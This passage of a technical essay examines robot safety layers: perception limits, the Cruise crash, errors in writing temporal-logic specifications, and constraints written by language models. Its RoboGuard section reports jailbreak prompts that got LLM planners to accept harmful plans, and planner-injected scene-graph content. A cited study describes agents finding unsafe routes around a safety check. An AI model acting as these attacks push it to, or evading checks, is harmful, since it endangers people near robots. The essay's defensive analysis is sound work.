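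Engineers could calibrate the loading bay separately, and the layer could use the wider bound whenever it can't rule out dim light. This protects against the conditions they calibrated for, but not against ones nobody considered, such as a polished floor. Wan and colleagues point to statistical bounds that rely only on how the sensor noise behaves, not on how the planner chose its actions. Such bounds exist for linear regression, but extending them to the changing state of a moving robot requires further assumptions, which engineers would have to state and justify.

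### When the sensors cannot tell two states apart

Some errors come from missing information rather than poor software. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. This assumption fails if a camera image of a shelf looks the same whether or not a person is standing behind the shelf.

Wan and colleagues work out the consequences in their second theorem. Imagine a robot approaching a glass door that may be open or closed. Its planner proposes to drive through, which is safe only if the door is open. The theorem relates three quantities:

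- ᾱ is the tolerated risk: when the door is closed, the layer certifies an unsafe action with probability at most ᾱ.
- β is the allowance for unnecessary refusals: when the door is open, the layer refuses to let the robot through with probability at most β.
- δ is the total-variation distance between what the layer can observe in the two cases, the largest difference in probability that any pattern of readings can have between them. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both cases and 1 if they distinguish the cases perfectly.

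The theorem is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ = 0.6 and the tolerated risk is 0.01, then β is at least 0.39, which means the layer must block the robot at least 39 percent of the time when the door is open.

Suppose the layer admits the robot 70 percent of the time when the door is open. The probability of any pattern of readings differs by at most 60 percentage points between an open door and a closed one, so the layer must admit the robot at least 10 percent of the time when the door is closed. To reduce that to 1 percent, it can admit the robot at most 61 percent of the time when the door is open. The proof makes no assumption about how the layer reaches its decision, so the limit applies to any algorithm.

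More readings can increase δ, but perhaps too slowly for a moving robot. For sensors whose readings depend linearly on the state and have independent Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of readings. If that limit is 0.1 for one reading, the robot needs at least 99 readings to reach 0.99, the value at which a 1 percent risk no longer forces any refusals. At 20 readings a second, this takes about five seconds, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels almost 10 m. If no available reading distinguishes the states, δ stays at zero however many readings the robot takes.

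The theorem doesn't imply that robots with limited sensors are unsafe. Wan and colleagues allow three ways out:

- Engineers can exclude the dangerous state before operation, for example by removing the glass door or fixing it open. This exclusion then becomes part of the design-time certificate.
- The robot can restrict itself to actions that are safe in both states. It might drive towards the door slowly enough to stop in front of it, without ever determining whether it is open.
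- If no proposal is safe in both states, the robot can hand control to the fallback.

These options are exhaustive only if the layer has to be safe in every state it can't rule out. Engineers could also accept a larger risk, or add a sensor that detects glass, which would raise δ. But no layer can keep both the risk and the refusals low with its existing sensors.

### What the layer and the planner share

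An extra sensor helps only if it adds information the others lack. If a language model plans from a camera image and the safety layer checks the plan against the same image, both may overlook a glass door. A valid bound on the layer's own errors already accounts for such misses, but without one, engineers can't assume the planner will avoid the hazards the layer misses.

The same problem can arise with a shared map. Suppose warehouse staff move a glass partition half a metre without updating the map. The planner draws a route through the partition's new position, and the route passes the layer's check. Because both use the same outdated map, their agreement is no evidence that the route is safe.

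Separate sensors can also be linked in less obvious ways. A camera and a laser scanner may be mounted on the same bracket, so that one knock misaligns both. Two networks trained on the same recordings will both have missed any rare scenes the recordings lack. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, warns that shared representations and data create common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several parts at once. It also notes that a planner that optimises over such a model can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A safety layer that uses the same model will make the same overoptimistic predictions. A language model that writes the constraints for its own plans raises a similar concern.

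Some safety filters share almost everything with the policy above them, including the camera images they receive. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot arm that picks up an open bag without spilling the contents. Spilling is hard to express as an equation, so people labelled camera images as safe or failed. The filter converts each image into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning a network has learned from data, and uses learned models to predict which actions lead to failure. On the real arm, the share of attempts that completed the task safely rose from 38 percent with an earlier latent filter, which switched abruptly to a fallback, to 80 percent with one that adjusted the actions smoothly. The method is useful for tasks that a conventional barrier function can't handle, but the learned approximations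 carry no formal guarantee, and a fifth of the attempts still weren't completed safely. The latent state may also omit a hazard, and it would be hard for people to check. The trusted base therefore includes the image encoder, the learned dynamics and the people who labelled the failures.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

A fallback also depends on perception, because the software has to identify the situation before it can choose the right manoeuvre. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 is an example, although it involved no language model. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

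Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which mainly covered what the company told regulators and excluded safety engineering. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident second by second from that report and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The taxi had been tracking the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. It lost track of her two seconds before it hit her itself, and then recognised her only intermittently. It began to brake because something occupied the road ahead, but too late, and struck her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again a twentieth of a second later.

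According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the taxi would either pull out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision, depending on the type of impact and its apparent severity. It made that second movement, the pullover, because the software mistook this collision for a side impact. Exponent found that the software had failed to locate the woman and was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

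The taxi's body had blocked much of the laser scanners' view of her. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, meaning it found no broken component and no program that departed from its design. The designers intended the manoeuvre for a side impact, but the taxi carried it out in a different situation.

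The pullover was meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. It also doesn't cover the danger of getting there. In Wan and colleagues' terms, the software faced two possible states, a side impact and a person under the car. Pulling over was acceptable only in the first, while staying still would have blocked a lane but been acceptable in both.

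Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including underneath it, and he thinks a short wait for remote staff is justified. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis may have influenced the design by giving engineers a reason to prefer a fallback that cleared the road.

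The estimate should have become less certain when Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian, but the software acted on a single interpretation. Wan and colleagues envisage an estimator that reports every state compatible with past observations. Such an estimator would have kept "under the car" among the possibilities until a sensor ruled it out.

A much simpler signal finally stopped the taxi. The woman's body resisted the motion, which made one wheel spin, and the software registered a problem with the vehicle's movement without recognising that a person was trapped. It stopped the taxi after about 20 feet, when the pullover could have continued for up to 100. This check worked because it relied on wheel motion rather than on identifying a pedestrian, but it came too late to prevent serious harm.

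Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed its collision detection. Cruise said that with the update, the taxi would have stayed still on 2 October. The update corrects one misjudged state, but it doesn't show how many others could trigger the wrong fallback.

### Testing perception where nobody has calibrated it

The simulations by Dean, Rober and their colleagues confirm that their layers can tolerate errors of an assumed size. To find out whether a bound holds elsewhere, engineers would have to set it in advance and test the robot in buildings not used for training or calibration. They would measure the true distances with independent equipment, such as a surveying laser. The main result would be the share of runs in which the error exceeded the bound at least once.

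The number of buildings matters more than the number of images. If the bound holds in each of 30 randomly chosen buildings, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about one in ten similar buildings. A million images from a single building cannot support that conclusion, because they all show the same lighting, floors and furniture.

Testers should run the robot with several planners, including one trained to seek out places where the distance error is largest. This would be the closest practical test of whether Γ, the perception term in Wan and colleagues' risk bound, holds for every planner. The tests should also limit what the robot can sense, using glass doors, darkness, a dirty lens and a mannequin lying against the chassis. Testers could then check whether the estimator reports a wider range of possible states, as a sound one would.

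Evaluations of perception systems should report how wide the estimated ranges are and how often the system declines to give one, alongside its errors. An estimator that always places a person between 0 and 10 m away may never be wrong, but a robot relying on it could hardly move, because it would always have to allow for the person being right next to it.

If the error rate in new buildings matched the calibrated rate for every planner, and the ranges were narrow enough for useful work, that would be good support for Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that learned perception can become trustworthy. If the error rate rose sharply, Bloomfield and Rushby's doubts would apply, and engineers would have to confine the robot to places they had tested or give the safety layer its own simpler sensor.

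## Whether people can write and check the safety specification

Accurate sensors and well-tested brakes help a robot follow whatever rule its engineers wrote, even a bad one. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's claim that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". The claim is sweeping, but it fits robots with a safety layer particularly well, because a proof can rule out many implementation errors.

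### Three ways a specification can fail

Sometimes nobody lists the hazard in the specification. Suppose the braking robot carries hot soup on a tray, but its specification mentions only the distance to people. When the safety layer brakes at 2 m/s² in front of someone, it may splash soup on them and burn them. Reading the formula would not reveal this danger, because the formula doesn't mention soup.

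In other cases the engineers know about the harm but measure the wrong thing. The distance d in the braking robot's specification runs from the person to the front of the robot's base, and the tray projects 0.5 m beyond the base. The layer starts full braking at d = 1.3 m, as designed. The tray reaches the person at d = 0.5 m, when the robot has braked over 0.8 m and is still moving at

√(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.8) = √0.8 ≈ 0.89 m/s

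At that moment h = 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8/4 = 0. The brakes and the distance sensor worked perfectly, and h never became negative, so the log contains no violation. Measuring d from the edge of the tray would fix this and move the braking point to 1.8 m. But someone may fit the tray a year after the engineers wrote the specification, without knowing where d is measured from.

A name in a formula can also refer to the wrong thing. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that plans from temporal-logic specifications, and states that the robot's correctness depends on the specification's "grounding", the link between names and objects or places. A robot told to stay out of the laboratory may enter it if its map labels the room next door "laboratory".

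The third failure is a formula that does not mean what its author intended. Suppose the robot must go no faster than 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within 2 m. Let n stand for "a person is within 2 m" and s for "the speed is at most 0.5 m/s". The correct formula is G(n → s), where the arrow means "if … then". An engineer who forgets the G writes n → s, which applies only to the first step. If nobody is nearby when the robot starts, that formula is satisfied, and a shield built from it will allow any speed from then on.

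### How often people write the wrong formula

The research for *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither he nor the audience, who knew some LTL, appeared to notice. Greenman and colleagues then spent two years asking people to translate between English and LTL in both directions, and to decide whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula.

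The study used a first round with 90 students to find promising questions. In the second round, 57 students wrote formulas, and 47 percent of the formulas were wrong. In the third, 29 researchers who had used LTL before got 28 percent wrong. In the fourth, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud and also got 47 percent wrong. The groups in these last three rounds did better at reading formulas, with error rates of 23, 15 and 24 percent respectively.

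The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the speed example. Errors with "always", mostly omissions, appeared in 47 of the 285 formulas from the second round, 7 of the 58 written by the researchers, and 10 of the 55 from the last round.

Many people misread "until". In LTL, "the arm stays locked until the door closes" requires the door to close eventually, which no safety layer can enforce. Half of the students in the second round and nine of the 11 in the last overlooked this kind of requirement, but only two of the researchers did.

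Some people also misused "eventually". Asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one step, they wrote that it is eventually on and then stays off, which also allows the light to flash several times before it stays off. Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a published robotics paper. Their own paper appears to be wrong in calling G(red) U ¬red, where ¬ means "not", impossible to satisfy. Under the standard definition of "until", the formula is true whenever the light is off at the start.

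The students all came from one course at one university, the questions were about coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and the students had no software to test their answers. Engineers with proper tools would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the formulas were short, and a tool that compares a program with its specification can't detect an error that both contain. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports incorrect reference formulas, and others that are trivially true or false, in published collections that researchers use to test translation from English into LTL.

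*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online course companion built from the list of misconceptions. Each wrong option in its multiple-choice questions matches a known misconception, and users get more practice on the ones they seem to hold. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23 percent of the answers were wrong. Errors with "always" were again the most common, at 29 percent of the wrong answers. Prasad and colleagues do not report whether users improve.

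### Whether people notice an unsafe specification

An author's mistake does less damage if a reviewer catches it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people catch such mistakes. Its 62 participants included members of the public and specialists from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's plans. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red opponents, which never moved. The participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether at least one would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

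Each participant made 30 of these judgements and earned money for correct ones. The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33 percent. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent, slightly above the participants' average.

Participants leaned towards "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Accepting a bad safety specification is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, which mostly wastes time.

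Knowledge of formal methods helped a little, with a rank correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. But the 13 participants who knew the subject well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole explanation for their mistakes.

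The experiment included only thirteen experts, and formal-methods researchers seldom practise this kind of checking by hand. None of the participants had seen the game before, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents, with no risk of injury. For these reasons, Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real robots. But there was also little evidence that people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed they can, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

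Hurley and colleagues followed up with 55 participants and a similar game, to test whether having to work through examples would help. Two of the groups had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. One of these groups also had software that rejected any path that broke the specification.

The group that drew no paths scored 62 percent, the group that drew paths without feedback scored 66 percent, and the group that drew paths with feedback scored 67 percent. These differences were not significant, although drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall average of 65 percent is not an improvement on the earlier 45 percent, because with only two possible answers, guessing would now score 50 percent. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up. They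 found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approval needs further testing. Siu and colleagues had seen signs of this bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data.

Checking a specification by working through examples may fail because people choose reassuring ones. Participants who wrongly approved an unsafe specification were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but they missed a path that it allowed and that led to a loss. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. A reviewer of a safety layer should do the same, because the guarantee has to hold for every planner.

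### Short rules and the checks engineers can add

Many safety layers need simpler formulas than these. The braking robot's specification is one inequality that must always hold, while the capture-the-flag specifications had 17 to 49 symbols in the first experiment and 43 to 97 in the second. An engineer who compares d with a drawing of the robot can notice the tray and find the missing half-metre, which nobody could do by reading the weights of a neural network.

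This has some experimental support. In simulated driving tasks, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) found that people could work out the output of a decision tree or a written rule more easily than that of a neural network, and could check it faster. The capture-the-flag experiments included no neural networks, so they do not show that formulas are worse than neural networks. But a safety review requires making sure that a rule excludes every bad situation, which is harder than working out what the rule does in one situation.

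Engineers can also use methods that depend less on reading. The table gives a rough judgement of which failures each one can catch.

| Method | Unlisted hazard | Wrong measurement | Wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification patterns | No | No | Common slips, such as a missing "always" |
| Vacuity and consistency checks | No | No | Trivial or contradictory formulas |
| Simulating what the rule permits | Only if the simulator includes the hazard | Yes, if the simulator includes the whole robot and its load | Often, if people see the right examples |
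| Hazard analysis | Many, but never certainly all | Often | No |
| Independent review | Sometimes | Often, if the reviewer knows the robot | Some, though reviewers may approve too readily |

Specification patterns are ready-made sentences with gaps, such as "whenever …, then …", which software turns into formulas. Greenman and colleagues mention a collection that Menghi and colleagues based on hundreds of written robot missions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes similar tools that use structured English or graphics. A pattern would have supplied the missing G in the speed rule, but an engineer can still choose the wrong pattern or enter 2 m when people need 4 m.

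A simpler notation may also help. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) splits a long formula into levels. In a survey of 25 people with a technical education, respondents understood this version faster and more accurately than standard LTL. However, the analysis left out people who had answered poorly, who would most need the help.

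A vacuity check looks for formulas that are true for a trivial reason. For the speed rule, the software replaces s with "false" and tests the formula again on a model of the robot. This turns n → s into n → false, which still holds if the robot always starts with nobody nearby, so the speed limit has no effect. The correct formula becomes G(n → false), which means that nobody ever comes near. That is false in any model where someone can come near the robot, so the correct formula passes the check. A consistency check looks for rules that cannot all hold together, such as one that requires the robot to clear a doorway and another that forbids it to move while someone stands there.

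Software can also make deliberate changes to a correct behaviour and count how many the specification rejects. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) uses such a measure to find specifications that pass a checker but verify nothing. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), expert reviewers had rated a program specification "strong" before a similar test showed that it was incomplete. The braking robot's distance rule would pass the vacuity and consistency checks even with the tray attached, because the formula is neither trivial nor contradictory.

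To check a safety rule, engineers have to see what it permits. A program called STL Debugger shows users example behaviours that satisfy a formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and reports, from experience rather than a controlled test, that it was useful even to authors with a background in logic. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) found that people with no training in logic could describe and recognise a simulated car's behaviour through a suitable interface, although some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints. Diagrams of a formula's structure can also help. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), engineers can use a tree diagram to correct machine-translated formulas, since the initial translation gave 13 of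 112 industrial requirements the wrong meaning.

Hurley and colleagues propose that software choose the examples, so that people don't pick only reassuring ones. STL can measure how narrowly a behaviour satisfies a formula, so a program can search for behaviours that barely comply. For the braking robot, the search would find the stop in which h falls to zero. The viewer sees the tray hit the person if the simulator includes the tray, but sees a safe stop 0.3 m away if the simulator shows the robot as a plain disc the size of its base. In either case, the viewer doesn't see the soup unless someone thought to simulate it.

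In hazard analysis, which comes before writing the formula, engineers and people who know the workplace go through everything the robot does and ask what could happen if it did so too early, too late, too hard or not at all. "Braking too hard with a full tray" should lead them to consider that the soup could spill, and a kitchen worker may think of this sooner than a control engineer. This is the only method in the table whose main purpose is to find hazards that the specification leaves out. They have to repeat the analysis when the robot gets a new tray or a new job, and it doesn't help with a missing G in the formula.

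Independent review can catch errors that proofs miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author compared 300 formal program specifications with their plain-language descriptions, without consulting a language model. The project found 14 errors in the specifications. Review alone found nine of them, after a theorem had already been proved about the wrong statement, and three turned up in both the review and the proofs. With only one reviewer, nobody knows how many errors remained. This kind of review also needs a written description to compare against, and a kitchen robot rarely comes with one that covers everything that could go wrong.

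Two engineers could also write the formula separately and compare their versions, since software can always determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent and, if they are not, show a sequence of events on which they differ. If each engineer made an error with "always" in 12 percent of formulas, like the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' third round, and their mistakes were independent, both would make one in about 1.5 percent. The true figure would be higher, because some English sentences mislead almost everyone. If both engineers measured from the base, comparing their formulas would not reveal the tray.

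### Counting the errors that get through

Nobody has yet tested these methods together on a real robot's specification. A good trial would give teams of engineers a mix of correct specifications and ones with planted errors, such as missing operators and distances measured from the wrong point, so that a team could not score well by rejecting everything. Some teams would work only from the text, and others would also have patterns, automatic checks and a simulator. If a team found all of 59 planted errors, it could claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent of errors of that kind, but the result would not cover kinds of error that nobody had thought of.

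To estimate how many hazards remain unlisted, two teams could analyse the same robot separately. Suppose each finds 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so if it found half of all hazards, there are about 40 in total. The two lists together contain 30, which leaves about ten that neither team found. The real number is probably larger, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

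Records from robots at work would provide the most direct evidence. Operators could investigate every injury and near miss in which the layer's log shows no violation, and use an independent camera to check whether the reported distances were correct. If the distances were correct, as with the tray, the fault lies in the specification. A published count of such cases per thousand hours of operation would show how often a robot's specification misses real harm, and whether the number falls as engineers correct the rules. It would also provide some evidence on the dispute over specifications between Dickson and Dalrymple and colleagues.

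## What happens when a language model writes the constraints

Many hazards depend on how objects are combined. A robot can safely carry water over a bare table or a dry sponge over a laptop, but carrying water over a laptop may ruin it. To list such hazards by hand, engineers would have to consider every combination of held object, nearby object and spatial relationship, such as "above" or "around". With 200 kinds of object and 12 relationships, that is 200 × 200 × 12 = 480,000 combinations, most of them harmless.

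A language model can evaluate each combination when the robot encounters it. It could also have flagged the soup on the braking robot's tray, which the engineers forgot to include in the specification. These are good reasons to let a language model write constraints, but doing so adds the model to the trusted base.

### Which part is learned and which part is proved

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) use a language model only to translate the safety rules. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 turns each one into an LTL formula, and an expert checks the formulas before the robot starts. Software combines the formulas into one automaton, which tracks what has happened so far and blocks any action that would break a rule. The planner then receives an explanation of the violation and proposes a different action.

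Only the translation is learned here. The automaton enforces the formulas exactly, as long as the software has correct facts about the robot's surroundings and what each action changes. Yang and colleagues assume these facts are perfect, and in their household tests the facts came from the simulator.

One of their examples shows what the expert has to look out for. The rule "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes

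¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)

The translation matches "fridge" to a freezer, which is harmless only if the home has no separate fridge. The "until" also requires the salmon to reach the freezer eventually, but the English rule allows the robot to leave both the pie and the salmon alone.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues let the language model choose the rules as well. Their robot arm uses a 3D map that labels each object around it. GPT-4o receives the names of the held object and the nearby objects, and outputs which positions are unsafe, whether the arm should approach slowly, and whether it must limit rotation. When the arm is holding water near a laptop, for example, the unsafe position is "above". A conventional program then fits a smooth surface around the laptop and the space over it, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper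 outside that surface.

The barrier function's guarantee applies to the surface GPT-4o asked for, whether or not the request was right. Brunke and colleagues made the rotation rule a penalty instead of a strict constraint, because a strict one could leave the optimisation program without a solution. The penalty reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75 percent, but no theorem guarantees that the cup stays upright.

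On a test set with more than 50 constraints, GPT-4o found 99 percent of the constraints people had listed, but only 60 percent of the constraints it proposed were on the list. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so GPT-4o may make more errors on new scenes.

In 40 remote-controlled runs with the filter on, the arm never broke a constraint. When it carried water near a laptop and books with a filter that covered only collisions, it was in violation 42 percent of the time. These figures count only violations of the constraints the system had generated. If GPT-4o had overlooked a hazard, the arm could have caused harm that the figures don't include.

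The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) takes its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", instead of a formula. A neural network uses the sentence and camera images to estimate how safe each proposed action is. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a similar action with a higher estimate. The method is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but the whole filter is learned, and the network only approximates the value function V. Tabbara and colleagues say that the filter does not guarantee that the constraint is satisfied.

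The tests used 50 simulated scenes for each task. The filter reduced the share of episodes in which the robot hit a forbidden object from 76 to 46 percent when it moved a block, and from 84 to 72 percent when it wiped a table. The filter also reduced successful block placements from 100 to 40 percent. Poor perception can't fully explain the remaining collisions, because a version that received exact object positions from the simulator still had collisions in 46 percent of the block-moving episodes.

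The filter did respond to the wording. In a separate test that steered the robot towards an object, the robot touched it in 26 percent of cases when the sentence named the object and in 74 percent when the sentence didn't.

Training such a filter requires examples labelled as failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to judge from images whether a robot had broken a stated constraint. The model with the highest overall accuracy recognised 56 percent of the failures, and several others called almost every image safe. The researchers therefore used distances from the simulator to train the filter.

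### RoboGuard's theorem

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) combines constraints written by a language model with a proof that the robot will follow them. Its system, RoboGuard, checks the plans a language model makes for a wheeled robot. The designers supply a few general rules in English, which in the main tests were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

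As the robot explores, it builds a scene graph, a map that lists regions, the objects in them and the paths between them. A separate language model reads the rules, the robot's available commands and the scene graph. It reasons about each rule in writing, then expresses it as LTL constraints. For example, if the graph shows a person in a region called sidewalk_2, the model might write G(¬goto(sidewalk_2)).

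RoboGuard converts the constraints into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it step by step. If the automaton accepts the plan, the robot carries it out. If it doesn't, RoboGuard discards the plan and falls back on the safety constraints alone.

The theorem states that this second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the safety constraints, φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. Ravichandran and colleagues concede that safety therefore depends on whether φ_safe, which the language model inferred, matches what the designer means by safety.

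A match also requires the formula to cover everything the robot's commands can do. The formula G(¬goto(sidewalk_2)) only forbids commanding the robot to go to sidewalk_2. But goto uses the shortest route through the graph, so a command to go to another region may take the robot across sidewalk_2. Unless another constraint or the navigation software prevents this, the robot can satisfy the formula and still drive at the person. Ravichandran and colleagues also acknowledge that LTL may not suit hazards that depend on the robot's dynamics, and that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures.

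### How often unsafe plans got through

The simulated tests used 70 harmful requests of seven kinds, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each request in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor environment, giving 210 evaluations per type of attack. With hostile prompts designed to get past the planner's own safety training, the unguarded robot accepted unsafe plans 92.3 percent of the time. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 percent, or about five cases in 210. The rate rose to 5.2 percent when the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's internal state. RoboGuard did not block any of the harmless tasks.

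A trial on a real robot recorded no unsafe plans, but it used only 35 harmful requests, too few to establish a low rate.

Because RoboGuard enforces its constraints exactly, Ravichandran and colleagues trace the failures to constraints that were missing or wrong. In some cases, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The 5.2 percent therefore mainly measures how well the language model writes constraints.

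It probably also understates the risk from the worst possible planner. Wan and colleagues' theorem equates the worst-case risk with the probability that the constraints allow at least one unsafe plan. An attacker with a limited number of tries will find only some of these plans.

Partial constraints can fail in the same way outside robotics. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with software agents that carry out transactions. A safety check blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a single study.

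In a separate experiment, limited to the office environments, Ravichandran and colleagues changed how the language model wrote the constraints. When the model used its usual written reasoning, 4.3 percent of attacks succeeded. Without that reasoning, 12.8 percent did, and when they also made the model's output more random, 25.7 percent did. The theorem applies equally to all three versions, even though the worst let through six times as many unsafe plans as the best, because it takes the constraints as given.

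### The same model as planner and constraint writer

GPT-4o served as both the planner and the constraint writer in these tests, so the two are independent mainly in what they read. Because only the planner receives the user's messages, a message that misleads it cannot directly mislead the constraint writer. The drop from 92.3 to 2.3 percent is good evidence that this separation protects against hostile users.

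It offers less protection against gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge. If GPT-4o doesn't recognise a brand of drain cleaner as corrosive, the planner might leave the bottle on a low shelf in a playroom, and the constraint writer would have no reason to forbid it.

The results offer weak evidence of this problem. When the harmful requests were worded plainly, the planner complied 1.3 percent of the time without RoboGuard and 0.2 percent with it. RoboGuard therefore missed about one unsafe plan in six, compared with one in 40 under the hostile prompts. Shared gaps would produce this pattern, because the constraint writer would miss the same harmful requests that the planner fails to recognise. But 0.2 percent of 210 evaluations is less than one case, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

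The planner and the constraint writer also share the scene graph, so if the mapping software misses a person, both will too. The planner may also be able to affect the graph, because one of its commands sends a question of its choice about an object to a vision–language model and returns updates to the graph. If the constraint writer reads those updates, unverified content prompted by the planner reaches the safety layer, which Wan and colleagues' no-bypass rule forbids.

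Engineers could use a model from a different company to write the constraints. This would help where the two models make different mistakes, but tests of translation into LTL suggest that different models often make the same ones.

### How a valid formula hides the wrong meaning

Suppose a household robot must stay out of the kitchen while the stove is on. The correct formula is

G(stove_on → ¬in_kitchen)

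A language model might instead write

G(stove_on → F ¬in_kitchen)

Both formulas are valid LTL, use the right names and differ by one letter. But F means "eventually", so the formula with F requires only that whenever the stove is on, the robot is outside the kitchen then or later. The robot could enter while someone is cooking, stay for an hour and leave after the meal without violating it.

A safety layer that enforces the formula with F may never have to keep the robot out of the kitchen, because the robot can still comply by leaving later, however long it has been there. A syntax checker would accept the formula, and the layer would log no violations.

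Software can catch this particular error by checking whether a formula is a safety specification, which the formula with F is not. But engineers can't simply ban "eventually". RoboGuard's instructions to its language model recommend a formula of this kind for rules against blocking a place:

G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a))

The formula lets the robot pass through a doorway as long as it does something else later. It doesn't limit how long the robot may stay there. Read literally, it doesn't even require the robot to leave, because a plan that goes to the doorway and then answers a question contains a later step that isn't goto(a).

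### Translation accuracy in 2026

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on translating 5,900 English sentences into LTL. To make the sentences, they generated random LTL formulas, turned them into English by fixed rules and had other language models rephrase the results. The sentences used abstract names such as prop_1, and software checked whether each translation was logically equivalent to the original formula.

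In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used 15 requirements from real software documents. Six models translated each requirement five times, and people graded the 450 formulas by hand. The table also includes an earlier result for GPT-4o, from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*.

| Test | Model | Correct in meaning |
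|---|---|---|
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract sentences | Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7%, or 69.0% with examples in the prompt |
| Bayat and colleagues, abstract sentences | GPT-5.5 | 62.8%, or 66.8% with examples in the prompt |
| Bayat and colleagues, robot navigation | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, first attempt | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, first attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
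| Aerospace requirements, 2025 | GPT-4o | 49 of 112 (44%) |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Bayat and colleagues' random formulas contain up to 80 operators and names, far more than most safety rules, and accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Their benchmark also contained errors. After reviewing the sentences that every model had failed, they rewrote 29 percent of all the rephrased sentences, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

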